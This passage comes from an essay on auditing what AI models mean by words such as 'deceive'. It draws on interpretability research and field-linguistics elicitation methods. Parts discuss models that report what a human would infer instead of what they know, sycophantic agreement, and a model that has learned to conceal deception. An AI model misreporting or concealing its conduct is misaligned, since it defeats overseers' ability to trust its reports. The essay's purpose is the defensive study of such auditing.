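These worst-case arguments establish that training could produce a simulator, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a penalty on computing time could work with cleverly chosen data. They doubt that a model will have a radically different physics, and worry more about messy calculations that match no abstraction a person would recognise. They also count only clear errors about plain facts, such as where a diamond is. Answers that involve a concept like "deceive" are harder to judge because people disagree about some cases.

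### Two standards for a good translation

Building a direct translator requires a standard for correct translation. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) propose that two messages mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. They studied programs that had learned to cooperate in games by sending each other lists of 64 numbers, and they called these messages neuralese. Nobody speaks both neuralese and English, so they built a dictionary from records of programs playing with programs and people playing with people.

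A listener who observes x_b and receives message z forms a belief β(z, x_b), which gives a probability to each situation the speaker might be in. Andreas and colleagues measure how badly z′ translates z by

q(z, z′) = E[ D(β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b)) ]

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two beliefs are identical and grows as they diverge. E is an average over the contexts in which the messages occur. The dictionary uses the phrase with the smallest q.

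In one of their examples, a language has a separate name for each of three shapes, including a hexagon. A second language has only the words "few" and "many", which describe the number of sides, and "many" covers the hexagon and one other shape. A listener who hears "hexagon" gives the hexagon a probability of 1, and a listener who hears "many" gives it 1/2 if the two shapes are equally likely. The divergence between these two listeners' beliefs is ln 2, or about 0.69. For "few", the divergence is infinite because the listener rules the hexagon out. Belief matching therefore selects "many".

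Now suppose the listener has to pull the lever that matches the shape's size, and every shape is large except the other many-sided one. "Few" is then the only translation that guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever, although it gives the listener a false belief about the shape. Andreas and colleagues preferred to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the programs as well as work with them, and an auditor should want the same.

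They also prove that if q is at most D, a rational listener who relies on the translation loses at most √(2D) in expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. For "many" in the example, this limit is 1.18, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires a q of 0.005 or less, so the result is useful only if the other language has a nearly exact counterpart.

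The method did well at naming colors but much worse in a game in which two cars must avoid each other without seeing each other. In the test for that game, a listener had to tell from a message which of two situations the speaker was in, so guessing would score 0.5. Programs listening to programs scored 0.85, and a simulated human listening to people scored 0.77. With translation, the scores were 0.57 from program to human and 0.61 from human to program. A conventional translator, which picks the phrase most common in similar situations, scored 0.45 in both directions. The dictionary returns the closest phrase even when the match is poor, and a user could tell only by checking the value of q.

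Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*. They define a concept as a set of sentences T together with a set of objects M. M contains exactly the objects that every sentence in T is true of, and T contains exactly the sentences that are true of every object in M. A sound translation preserves this relation. Translating "red" as the Latin "rubrum" is sound, but translating it as "unum" ("one") is not, because some red things are not ones. Whether a translation is sound depends on which objects we compare. If the only red thing in the collection were a numeral 1, "unum" would also be sound.

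The same work defines a model m as interpretable to a user h if a translation τ satisfies

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

for every input x. Translating the model's conclusion has to give the same result as translating the input and letting the user draw the conclusion. Applied to a reporter, this gives the wrong verdict. The human simulator passes on every input, because its answers are what a person would infer from the same footage, and the direct translator fails whenever the footage would fool that person. Requiring sentences to stay true of the same objects gives the right verdict, but to apply it somebody has to know where the diamond is. Belief matching needs similar information, which Andreas and colleagues had because they could see the state of each game. (Both standards also assume that the two sides divide the world into the same objects or situations, which is what Quine's argument calls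 into question.)

### Xeno-representations and the counting argument

Neither standard promises that a good translation exists. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, argue that for some representations there may be none. They write M for the set of distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and H for the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts of their own. The rest,

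X = M \ H

consists of what they call xeno-representations. Being unfamiliar is not enough to put something in X. A mermaid is a new combination, but anyone who knows what women and fish are can understand it.

Much depends on what "adequately" means. No single word fits the feature described earlier that responds to both coffee and coffins, but a short phrase describes it well. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that is harder to describe. It is active for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a computer program's result. "Violated expectation" comes close, but the feature may represent something more specific. An automatic labeller might well label it "deception". This example is hypothetical, as are all the xeno-representations in the paper.

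Pierucci and colleagues use a counting argument to argue that such concepts could exist. Any set of internal states defines a property, namely belonging to that set. Suppose, as an idealisation, that a model has infinitely many possible states. Cantor's theorem then implies that even an infinite list could not include every set of states. An infinite list can include every finite description, starting with the shortest, so some properties must have no finite description.

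A real computer has a finite number of states, N, so every property of those states can be described. But there are 2^N properties, and most of their descriptions are very long. For example, a single activation stored in 16 bits can take 65,536 values. These have 2^65,536 subsets, each corresponding to a property. Specifying a typical subset takes about 65,536 bits, or about 8,000 characters of plain text.

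The mathematics is correct, but it only concerns which properties are possible. Nearly all of these subsets are arbitrary sets of values that would be useless to any model. The same argument applies to a thermometer's readings, and we don't conclude from it that thermometers have alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most such properties are not representations, and they say that whether trained models have any representations outside H is an empirical question.

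The infinite version of the argument can't supply any examples. It counts computer code as description, and a real model is a finite file of code and numbers that computes every distinction the model draws, so anything in X has a finite description. It may still have no description that is short enough, and close enough to familiar ideas, for a person to grasp. We can't find out how often that happens by counting.

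### Identifying a representation without interpreting it

The paper's more useful contribution is its distinction between identifying a representation and interpreting it. Researchers have identified a representation when they can locate it repeatedly by a stated method and intervene on it with stable effects, and they have interpreted it when they can say in human terms what it encodes. For instance, they might know that a pattern appears with certain proofs, pieces of music and social situations, and that suppressing it changes how the model plans, without knowing what those inputs have in common.

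A candidate xeno-representation has three signs:

- Researchers can find the same structure repeatedly across a defined set of contexts.
- Intervening on it changes the model's computation or behavior.
- Attempts to describe it give weak or changing answers while the structure itself stays the same.

The first two would be good practice in any study of representations. The second is hard to meet. Pierucci and colleagues describe experiments on artificial languages in which some sparse autoencoder features matched recognisable properties of the input but had little influence on the computation.

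Only the third sign separates a xeno-representation from a familiar one, and it is a failure by the people or programs describing the feature. A poor labelling method would produce the same failure, as would a feature that merges two ordinary concepts or a technical concept the labeller doesn't know. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that a candidate may turn out to have an ordinary interpretation. Repeated failure by different methods makes that less likely, but it can't show that no adequate human concept exists.

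Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly found human concepts in models because they have mostly looked for human concepts. They compare the puzzle to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why we see no aliens. Probes and subtracted averages both start from examples that somebody has sorted by a human category. Sparse autoencoders don't, but researchers commonly judge them by whether their features can be given readable labels.

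This is a good objection to inferring from the published findings that models contain only human concepts. It isn't evidence that models also contain concepts with no human counterpart, because these methods would produce much the same findings whether models had many such concepts or none.

Probes for human concepts can at least show where those concepts become hard to find. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a model that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in deeper layers. They describe this as a drift toward alien representations. They may be right, but the deeper layers could also hold the same concepts in a form the probes can't detect, or discard them after using them.

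### Evidence that models converge

Some evidence suggests instead that models' concepts do have human counterparts. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one was trained on images and another on text. If separately trained models arrive at the same structure, that structure may come from the world, and people may have arrived at it too.

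To test it, researchers give a vision model a set of images and a language model the captions. For each of the m items, they list the k items with the most similar activations in model A and do the same in model B. The overlap between the two lists, averaged over all items, is

(1/mk) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

where N_A(i) is the set of item i's nearest neighbors in model A. This is a local measure. Global measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all pairs of items at once.

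Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can score higher on such measures even when their representations are unrelated. The CKA score expected by chance grows with the length of the activations relative to the number of items. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the highest-scoring pair. Neighbor overlap is less affected by activation length, since its chance level for a single pair of layers is k/(m − 1) for k neighbors among m items, or about 1% for 10 neighbors among 1,024 items.

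Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeating the whole analysis many times with the captions shuffled among the images, and counting only similarity above the 95th percentile of those runs. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered CKA's correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models' representations are becoming more similar in which items are neighbors but not in the distances between items, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

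By contrast, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the agreement extends beyond local structure to a global one, the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest network of links that connects all the items. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88% of the links that two models' trees share join an item to its nearest neighbor, so the tree mostly repeats the local measure.

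Shi and colleagues also question the correction behind the Aristotelian hypothesis. For one family of language models, LLaMA-1, it turned a positive trend of 0.68 in global similarity into a negative one of −0.85. They attribute the reversal to correcting the best score over all layers, because the correction did not change the trend's sign when they compared fixed layers. They regard global convergence as an open question. Even the local result depends on how many items are compared, since another research team found that neighbor overlap collapses on larger sets. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to keeping the number of neighbors, k, fixed, because the ten nearest items in a larger set are much closer together.

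These results count against the idea that models sort familiar material in wholly alien ways, but they should only partly reassure someone who reads a model's answers in English. The agreement is between models, and Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could share a distinction that people lack. It is also an average over ordinary pictures and captions, so shifted senses of single words would barely affect it. For example, two systems could disagree about whether misleading someone under orders is deception and still give almost every caption the same neighbors.

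### New words for model concepts

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between machine and human concepts to grow as models scale and surpass people, although it seemed to shrink while models were catching up. They also write M and H for the concepts of machines and humans, but their sets only partly overlap, so H includes human concepts that a machine lacks. They suspect that even the shared concepts would differ on close inspection.

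That doesn't follow automatically, because a system can surpass people and still produce results in terms they understand. In 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry, and outside mathematicians could check and analyse its argument. (Whether the model's internal representations were equally familiar is a separate matter.)

Hewitt and colleagues recommend coining new words for model concepts. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Calling the concept sentiment_M instead would remind people that it probably differs from sentiment in ways that nobody has yet worked out. An auditor could write deception_M for the same reason. To be useful, a new word has to be general enough to apply in many situations and specific enough to be informative,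 and people have to be able to learn its meaning.

Hewitt and colleagues grant that a longer description in existing words may always be possible, which is a weaker position than that of Pierucci and colleagues. Their case for new words is that people can't do much with a concept that takes a paragraph to express. Without the word "house", for example, nobody could have formed "houseboat" or "courthouse". But a new word only removes a misleading suggestion, and someone still has to find out which cases the word covers.

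### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People can learn a concept from examples before they have a word for it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, without human games to learn from. They represented a concept as a vector v in the program's activations. To find one, they compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it rejected, and looked for a vector with few non-zero entries such that

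v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

where z⁺ is an activation from the preferred line and z⁻ one from the rejected line. Chess positions that score high on v then serve as examples of the concept.

Schut and colleagues first checked whether another network could learn the concept represented by each vector found this way. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of the example positions and tested whether its moves in other examples became more like those of the final version. This test removed 97.6% of the vectors as useless for teaching.

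They then checked for novelty by comparing how well they could rebuild each vector from activations recorded on AlphaZero's games and on human games. They dropped a concept if the human games worked just as well. This removed a further 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. Activations from AlphaZero's games also varied in more independent directions than those from human games, which suggests that AlphaZero's play involves patterns that are rare in human play.

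Four grandmasters, who had all won world championship titles, took part in the final stage. They first tried to find the best moves in example positions, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four improved, and Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the concepts were alien but learnable.

With only four players, it is hard to tell whether they learned a particular concept or just got used to AlphaZero's general style. Choosing the same moves in typical examples also doesn't show that a grandmaster and AlphaZero have the same concept. The player may have learned a similar rule that leads to different moves in unusual positions, in which case the human would be the one with the shifted sense. The study also could not have found an unteachable concept, because the first filter would have removed it. Some of the discarded 97.6%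 may be distinctions that only AlphaZero can use, and the rest may be noise.

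## How field linguists establish what a word means

Linguists who describe little-studied languages face much the same problem as the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero. Learning to use a word acceptably is easier than finding out exactly which cases it covers. These linguists work with consultants, native speakers who answer questions about their language, usually in a contact language that both know. Linguists call their planned questions and tasks elicitation.

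Current practice draws heavily on "On the Methodology of Semantic Fieldwork", a 2004 paper by Lisa Matthewson, who studies Indigenous languages of British Columbia. Matthewson argued that linguists who are not native speakers of a language can investigate fine points of meaning in it, even through a contact language, by asking speakers whether particular sentences suit particular situations. Some linguists had assumed that only native speakers could do this work.

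### Why recordings are not enough

Alexandra Aikhenvald, who compares grammars across many languages, wants linguists to rely on stories and conversations rather than elicitation, because she thinks invented sentences and translations produce artificial results. In *Semantic fieldwork*, Matthewson (2022) replies with one of Aikhenvald's own research questions, whether noun phrases can carry evidentials. Many languages have these markers, which show how the speaker knows something, for example by seeing it or hearing about it. A linguist who uses elicitation can put an evidential on a noun phrase, describe a suitable situation and ask speakers whether the sentence is acceptable. A linguist who uses only recordings has to wait for an example, and if none turns up, can't tell whether speakers reject such sentences or just had no occasion to use one.

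In a small language, the evidence a linguist needs could take a very long time to turn up in recordings. St'át'imcets, one of the languages Matthewson works on, had about 98 fluent speakers in 2018. She compares relying on recordings alone to studying gravity by waiting for apples to fall from trees, though she agrees that a chance observation can give someone a good idea.

This rule also applies to models. An automatic label for a sparse autoencoder feature starts from texts that happen to activate the feature, which is like working from recordings. A log of a model's past uses of "deceive" has the same weakness, since it doesn't show which cases the model would refuse to call deceiving. To find out, researchers have to construct cases and ask the model about them. Aikhenvald's worry still applies to some extent, because a model may treat an obviously invented case differently from a real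 one.

### Judgments of truth, fit and form

Matthewson gives English examples to show that people can judge sentences without any training. "Jane ate all the cookies and saved two for later" can't be true. If a mother of triplets tells a colleague "I have two", her statement is strictly true, since anyone with three children has two, but it is the wrong thing to say. When a baby smiles for the first time, his father can't sensibly say "He smiled again!"

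All of these sentences are grammatical, unlike "Again smiled he has the", which is ungrammatical in any situation. So a consultant may reject a sentence because it is false, unsuited to the context, or ungrammatical. A linguist who can't tell which reason applies could wrongly conclude from the mother's odd answer that "two" means "exactly two".

In *Semantic elicitation in the field*, Pasquereau (2022) uses separate tasks for these judgments. He works on Seri, a language of Mexico with no known relatives. In his truth task, consultants choose between "true", "lie" and "not a lie but could be more specific", and explain their choice. He requires each piece of data to include at least a sentence, a context, a response to a stated task, and information about the speaker.

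An auditor needs the same distinctions. A model may reject "The seller deceived the buyer" either as false or as too harsh a description of a client, so the auditor can offer "true but unfair" as a separate answer. Pasquereau's labels would not work here because they include "lie", which is too close to "deceived". The auditor also has to record the full prompt and the exact model version, since developers keep replacing models.

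Asking speakers what a word means is not always reliable, as Pasquereau's work on a Seri verb form illustrates. The form marks an action as multiple in some way, and he wanted to know whether speakers could use it in "Maria wrote a letter" if she wrote only one letter. He first gave the sentence without a context. One consultant accepted it. Another firmly rejected it and explained that the form was plural, so Maria must have written several letters. Pasquereau suggested various situations and kept pressing, but the consultant held to this rule.

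One evening Pasquereau put the sentence to a group of speakers that included the consultant who had rejected it despite his insistence. Someone thought of a very long letter that Maria writes in several stages, and the consultant said, "Aahh yes, that's true." The more specific situation had changed the consultant's mind. The rule about plurals had been a sensible theory about Seri, but it was wrong.

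Definitions are even less useful with a model. Its training data includes dictionaries and probably some philosophy articles about deception, so it can explain the human sense of "deceive" very well whether or not it applies the word that way. Its judgments about specific cases are better evidence. If a case leaves out details, the model will fill them in, and the auditor will not know exactly what case it judged. A case for "deceive" should state who knew what, who gave which orders and what each person was trying to achieve.

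### Translation as a clue

Matthewson (2004) warns that "translations should always be treated as a clue rather than a result". In *Folk definitions in linguistic fieldwork*, Dingemanse (2015) describes a fieldworker who took a remark to mean "they have already arrived" when it meant that they had started on their way. He stopped recording and rushed to the waterfront, but nobody was there.

Such mistakes can also get into published grammars. Hellwig's *Meaning and translation in linguistic fieldwork* (2010) traces how translations had obscured the meaning of words for properties such as size and color in the West Chadic languages of Nigeria. Hellwig's *Lexicalization of property concepts* (2012) gives the details for Goemai, one of these languages. Goemai speakers often translate a sentence with the word *b'áng* as "the water is red", but whenever Hellwig discussed these translations with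 speakers, they commented that the event had happened in the past. A linguist working from the translations alone would naturally write "red" or "be red" in the dictionary.

She then showed them video clips of water and hibiscus, which turns water red. In one clip, a woman walks by after the water has finished changing color, and speakers described the water with the plain verb *b'áng*. In another, the water is red throughout, and speakers used a longer form, *gòe-b'áng*, literally "a red one". They all agreed that the plain verb would be wrong there. So *b'áng* means "become red". Speakers had translated it as "is red" because water that has become red is normally still red.

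The grammar of Goemai supports this conclusion. The progressive form of a verb of becoming describes a change under way, as in "we are getting lean", but the progressive form of *d'óng*, "be good", describes something habitual, as in "her girl is always beautiful". Recorded stories could not have settled the matter because they contain too little information about what the water looked like at the time.

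Hellwig had no video evidence for related languages, so she had to reanalyse other people's published examples. In Angas, for instance, a word that means "big" also appears in the sentence for "the moon is waxing". She concludes that at least some of these words are verbs of becoming, but says her reanalysis could be mistaken. Earlier authors had often called such words adjectives or nouns, apparently because their English and Hausa translations were.

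A reader that describes an activation in English is also translating. Suppose it writes "the customer is angry" for a pattern that appears only when a customer becomes angry. The description would seem right for almost every conversation in which a customer loses their temper. Researchers could expose the error with a conversation in which the customer is furious from the first line to the last, because the pattern would be absent. They could also check how long the pattern persists after an outburst, which would be independent evidence of the kind Hellwig got from grammar.

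Amy Rose Deal's *Reasoning about equivalence in semantic fieldwork* (2014) discusses two assumptions that linguists often make when they use translations. The first is that a sentence and its translation have the same meaning. This assumption fails in the Goemai case. The second is that speakers of different languages will accept the same range of claims in the same context. Deal finds both assumptions highly useful but says that linguists should not follow either blindly, because languages differ in what is possible and practical to say in them.

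The assumption about acceptance can fail if a language has a word for "some" but no word for "all". English speakers who know that everyone left will avoid saying "some people left", because "all" would be more informative. Speakers of the other language may say it, even though their word means the same as "some". An auditor could misinterpret a reader's answers in the same way. If the only choices are "honest" and "deceptive", the reader may label a novelist "deceptive" because no better label is available. Adding "fiction" to the choices would test whether this is the reason.

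### Seven kinds of task

Bohnemeyer (2011), in *A practical epistemology for semantic elicitation in the field and elsewhere*, classifies elicitation tasks by what the consultant receives and what the consultant gives back. He finds seven useful combinations, and all of them have a counterpart for a model:

| Task | Consultant receives | Consultant gives | Possible version for "deceive" |
|---|---|---|---|
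| Association or completion | A phrase in the language under study | Another phrase in that language | List the kinds of things that can deceive someone |
| Translation | A phrase in either language | Its equivalent in the other | Reword a sentence without "deceive" |
| Production in a scenario | A described situation | A phrase that suits it | Sum up this sale in one sentence |
| Description | A picture, video or object | A phrase that describes it | Say what happened in this video |
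| Judgment | A sentence, usually with a context | A verdict | Decide whether "The seller deceived the buyer" is true here |
| Explication | A sentence | A paraphrase or a suitable situation | Invent a case in which the sentence would be true |
| Demonstration | A phrase | An action or a choice of objects | Deceive the other player in this game |

Production and description tasks show which word comes to mind first, so a linguist who used only these might think that speakers reject a word that they merely use less often. Judgment tasks show the full range of situations a word can apply to. In *Semantic elicitation*, Berthelin (2020), who works on two dialects of the Inuit language Inuktut, adds tasks based on minimal pairs of sentences. She asks consultants to explain the difference between the two sentences, or describes a situation and asks which sentence suits it better. Asking for an explanation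 is useful early on because the answer may include a distinction that the linguist had not thought of. Asking a model for one could suggest rival senses to test.

Bohnemeyer's "Golden Rule" for any task is that a response becomes evidence only once the linguist knows how the speaker understood the task and the stimulus, and what the speaker meant by the response. In his example, he wanted to find out which verbs in Yucatec Maya, a language of Mexico, describe events with a built-in end point. In English, someone who was pushing a cart and stopped has pushed a cart, but someone who was drawing a circle and stopped may not have drawn one. Bohnemeyer described a scene in which Pedro was singing until Pablo interfered, and asked whether Pedro had sung. Most of the speakers he asked said no, because they normally understood this form of the verb to mean singing a song, and Pedro had not finished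 his.

The Golden Rule is harder to follow with a model, because asking it how it understood the question only produces another answer in the same English, which may also be confabulated. It is safer to vary the wording and the facts and see which changes affect the answer.

### Fixing one reading of a word with several

Some words have so many uses that a speaker's judgment of whether a sentence is acceptable reveals little about what they mean. Abramovitz and Močnik (2023), in *Using Matching Tasks in Semantic Fieldwork*, faced this problem with the verb *ivək* in Koryak, a highly endangered language of northeastern Russia. Depending on the sentence, it can mean "say", "suggest", "think", "allow for the possibility", "hope", "fear" or "wish". If a speaker accepts a sentence with *ivək*, the linguist does not know which meaning the speaker had in mind. Many of the speakers they consulted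 also seemed uncomfortable judging whether sentences fit imagined situations.

Russian, the contact language, has a separate verb for each of these attitudes. Abramovitz and Močnik therefore used what they call a matching task. They described a situation, gave consultants a Koryak sentence and a Russian one, and asked whether the Koryak sentence could express the same thought as the Russian one in that situation. In one case, someone has taken an exam and doesn't know the result yet. The consultants agreed that a sentence with *ivək* could express "I hope that I did well".

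Consultants tended to translate word for word when the linguists asked whether the two sentences had the same "meaning" rather than the same "thought".

A Russian sentence could suggest a reading that the consultant would not otherwise have had. Abramovitz and Močnik reply that consultants would not then consistently reject some readings, as they do with "know" and "imagine" for *ivək*. This makes it unlikely that suggestion explains all the results, though it might still have influenced a few doubtful cases. Some other evidence doesn't depend on matching. Consultants accept a sentence in which *ivək* describes a man's attitude both to its raining and to its not raining. That makes sense if the verb means "allow for the possibility", but it would be a contradiction if it meant "believe", and consultants reject the same sentence with the Koryak verb for "believe".

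When a model reports "deception", an auditor could use a matching task. The auditor would ask the model whether the word, in this case, expresses the same thought as "someone is trying to make another person believe something false", and then whether it matches "someone is disobeying an instruction". Some of the proposed matches should be clearly wrong, so that the auditor can see whether the model ever rejects one.

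The matching sentence is less independent for a language model than it was in the Koryak study. Koryak consultants had learned Russian at school from other people. The model learned "believe" and "false" in the same training as "deceive", so their meanings may have shifted along with it. Plainer sentences reduce the risk. "He told her the brakes worked, and he knew that they didn't" has fewer words whose meanings could shift unnoticed than a definition of deception does.

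### When the question changes the answer

Sardinha (2022), in *The perils of combining translation tasks and judgment tasks*, describes a problem she caused in her own research on Kwak'wala, a language of coastal British Columbia. She was studying what determines whether the object of a verb takes an accusative or an instrumental marker. She would describe a situation to a consultant and ask for a translation of an English sentence. Then she would swap the marker in the consultant's answer and ask whether the altered sentence also suited the situation, which gave her two pieces of data from one scenario.

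It often worked well. After the linguist swapped the marker in a sentence about putting a hat away, the consultant replied, "You're using the hat to put the hat away."

Four consultants did the combined task in the summer of 2016. All had worked with Sardinha for at least five years and were used to both translating and judging. Two accepted some of the altered sentences and rejected others, and their judgments matched how they spoke. The other two accepted nearly everything, even the verb for "afraid" with an accusative object, a combination Sardinha never heard either of them use spontaneously.

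The transcripts show one of the two consultants changing her judgments during a single session. At first she said she wouldn't use the altered form herself, but other people might. Later she called an altered sentence "the proper sentence" and said of her own, "Not mine. I always forget a little something." The other consultant decided she had been using the accusative too much and said she would use the instrumental from then on.

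Sardinha thinks the pattern of questions misled the speakers. She always asked about a sentence slightly different from the one they had just given, and they knew she also worked with other speakers. They could reasonably infer that she was correcting them. From then on they were guessing what the wider community might say, which no speaker can reliably do. This explanation rests on the remarks of two people, but it fits the change during the session. Repeated questioning can also change judgments by itself. Majid (2012), in *A Guide to Stimulus-Based Elicitation for Semantic Categories*, cites earlier research in which it made people more likely to accept sentences previously considered ungrammatical.

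Sardinha recommends telling consultants in advance that the linguist makes the altered sentences from theirs and doesn't know whether the altered ones are right. Long runs of such questions are best avoided. Linguists can also collect translations in one session and judgments in another, though this takes almost twice as long as combining them. Sardinha stopped using the combined task with the two affected consultants and doesn't know whether it could work with them again.

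Auditors can easily make the same mistake. Suppose a model writes that a seller "left out some information" and the auditor asks, "Would 'deceived' also be correct?" The model may agree only because the question suggested it, so its "yes" is weak evidence of how it uses "deceived". Separate sessions are easy to run with a model. The auditor can open a new conversation, describe the sale again and ask about "deceived" without including the earlier answer. If the auditor suspects that a "no" depends on an unstated detail, as it did with the Seri letter, they can add that detail in the new conversation, where nothing suggests that the first answer was unwelcome.

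### Pictures, video and fieldwork without a contact language

Pictures and videos, like Hellwig's clips, reduce the influence of the linguist's own words. Majid points out that the wording of a question can prime speakers to give a similar phrase even when it isn't the natural one. With a picture, the linguist also knows exactly what the speaker was describing. Majid gives the example of a language with a special grammatical form for "a few". To find out whether it means exactly four or can include two, and where "many" begins, a linguist can show speakers pictures of different numbers of objects and see where they switch forms. This establishes the form's extension, the range of quantities it applies to, but the linguist still has to work out its meaning.

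A similar series of cases could locate the boundary of "deceive" in a model's answers. In the first, a seller might mention a fault; in the second, mention it only in small print; in the third, keep quiet about it; and in the fourth, deny it when asked. The auditor would note the case at which the model starts to use "deceived" and compare it with the case at which people do.

Pictures can mislead too. Bohnemeyer reproduces one that Westerners see as a galloping horse but Arrernte children in central Australia see as a dead horse lying in the dirt. Abstract states, such as intentions, are also difficult to show in a picture. For a model, the closest equivalent to a video may be a game or a simulated task in which the researchers control the facts. They can then ask the model about what happened without first describing it in words whose meanings might have shifted.

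Visual tests can also separate what a word means from what it usually suggests. The Yucatec sentence for "the marble went up the plank" suggests that the marble itself moved. But speakers can use the same verb for one of Bohnemeyer's clips in which the plank moves and the marble ends up on top, as long as they mention the moving plank. The verb therefore requires the marble to change location but not to move. Similarly, "deceive" may suggest harm without requiring it. An auditor could ask a model whether "They deceived her about the surprise party, and she was delighted" is contradictory. If the model answers yes, its meaning for "deceive" probably includes harm.

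Some linguists work without a contact language, like Quine's linguist with his "gavagai". The American linguist Kenneth Pike used to demonstrate this monolingual fieldwork to audiences, using objects such as leaves and sticks to get his first words from a speaker he had just met. The method avoids translation mistakes, but it is slow, and a linguist has to learn a good deal of the language before asking about anything that nobody can point to or act out.

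A monolingual study of a model would ignore its English descriptions and record how its activations and actions vary with the situation. Researchers used this method to build a dictionary for programs that exchange lists of numbers, because those programs did not produce English. To study "deceive", researchers could vary whether the model's listener ends up with a false belief and whether the model was under orders, then see which difference an activation tracks. They would still need English to report the result, but the model's use of the word would not have influenced it.

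### How a model differs from a human consultant

If a human consultant uses a word oddly, the linguist can ask other speakers to find out whether the usage is personal, regional or general. A model doesn't belong to a community of speakers. Two copies of the same model count as one speaker, and different models have learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who grew up in different families. If a model uses a word in a shifted sense, no group of speakers exists whose usage would make that sense correct. The auditor has to compare it with human usage, and should ask several people about the same cases because their judgments will vary too.

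When a Goemai speaker translates *b'áng* as "is red", the linguist can see that two languages are involved and that the translation may be wrong. A model learned the contact language, English, from human text and answers in it, so nothing on the surface marks its answer as a translation. A linguist would have the same difficulty with a consultant whose dialect sounded exactly like the linguist's own. If a reader produces the answer, it acts like an interpreter in fieldwork, and a strange answer may come from the reader instead of the model.

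Models also tend to agree with the people who question them. An auditor can measure this by asking about a sentence and its denial in separate conversations. Let *a* be the share of conversations in which the model says yes to "The seller deceived the buyer. Is that right?" and *b* the share in which it says yes to "The seller did not deceive the buyer. Is that right?" If its answers depend only on the case, then

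a + b = 1

If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.5, they add up to 1.4 instead of 1, and many of the yeses probably come from a habit of agreeing or from trouble with the word "not". The auditor could instead show both sentences in random order and ask which one is true, so that the model has no opinion to agree with.

Pasquereau repeats his questions over several sessions, and sometimes over several field trips, to find out which differences between answers reflect the language and which come from misunderstandings or vague contexts. The main advantage of working with a model is that it can answer the same question in 200 new conversations within minutes, and no answer can influence the next. If 180 of the answers are yes, the rate is 90%, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or about 2 percentage points. This rate only measures how consistently the model answers that wording. A misinterpretation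 of the question will probably recur in all 200 conversations, so the auditor also needs different wordings and cases.

Questions to a model are easy to repeat, which helps to answer another criticism of fieldwork. Edward Gibson and Evelina Fedorenko have argued that studies of meaning need many participants and many test sentences, in random order, with unrelated questions mixed in and participants who don't know the hypothesis. Matthewson thinks fieldworkers should adopt some of these practices, but that making fieldwork more experimental doesn't always improve it. An auditor can easily adopt nearly all of them. The exceptions are using many participants, since a model is only one speaker, and keeping participants unaware of the hypothesis, since the model's training data may include a description of the test.

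Fieldwork also relies on consultants answering in good faith. The Kwak'wala consultants who gave misleading judgments were trying to help, and a clearer explanation might have prevented the problem. A model that has deceived someone may have learned to hide it, and its answers about what counts as deception could be part of the concealment. An auditor should therefore ask what counts as deception in cases where the model has nothing to hide, such as sales between strangers, before asking about the model's own conduct.

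## How word meanings differ across languages and how the difference is measured

To compare word meanings across languages, researchers show the same colors, objects or events to speakers of many languages and record which words they use. The results show which kinds of words tend to differ in meaning between people who speak different languages, and which part of a word's range usually differs. A model's word meanings may differ from human ones in other ways, but these patterns are a reasonable place to start looking.

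### Colors: shared centers and different edges

In 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay claimed that all languages draw their basic color words from the same eleven categories. They had studied only 20 languages, sometimes through a single speaker, and critics pointed out that all the speakers also knew English. *World Color Survey* (Kay and Cook, 2015) describes the much larger study that followed. Fieldworkers tested an average of 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages. They showed each speaker 330 colored chips, one at a time, and asked for a short name for each. Then they showed all the colors together and asked the speaker to point to the best example of each word. The chips that speakers gave the same name show the range of colors the word covers, called its extension, and the best examples show the center of that range.

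Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, used the survey to test whether languages agree more than chance would allow. For each color word, they calculated the average position of the chips that speakers gave that name. They then rotated each language's set of names around the circle of hues by a random amount, which kept the set's internal layout but destroyed any match with other languages. In 1,000 rounds, the averages never clustered as tightly as they do in the real data. The best examples of the color words cluster even more tightly than the averages and lie close to the ones that English speakers choose. One likely reason is that moving one edge of a category shifts its average position but can leave its best example in place.

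The boundaries of color categories vary much more. The examples in *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* include Zuni, a language of New Mexico, whose word for yellow also covers what English speakers call orange, so a Zuni speaker would use the same word for lemons and carrots. In Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, one word covers most of green and blue.

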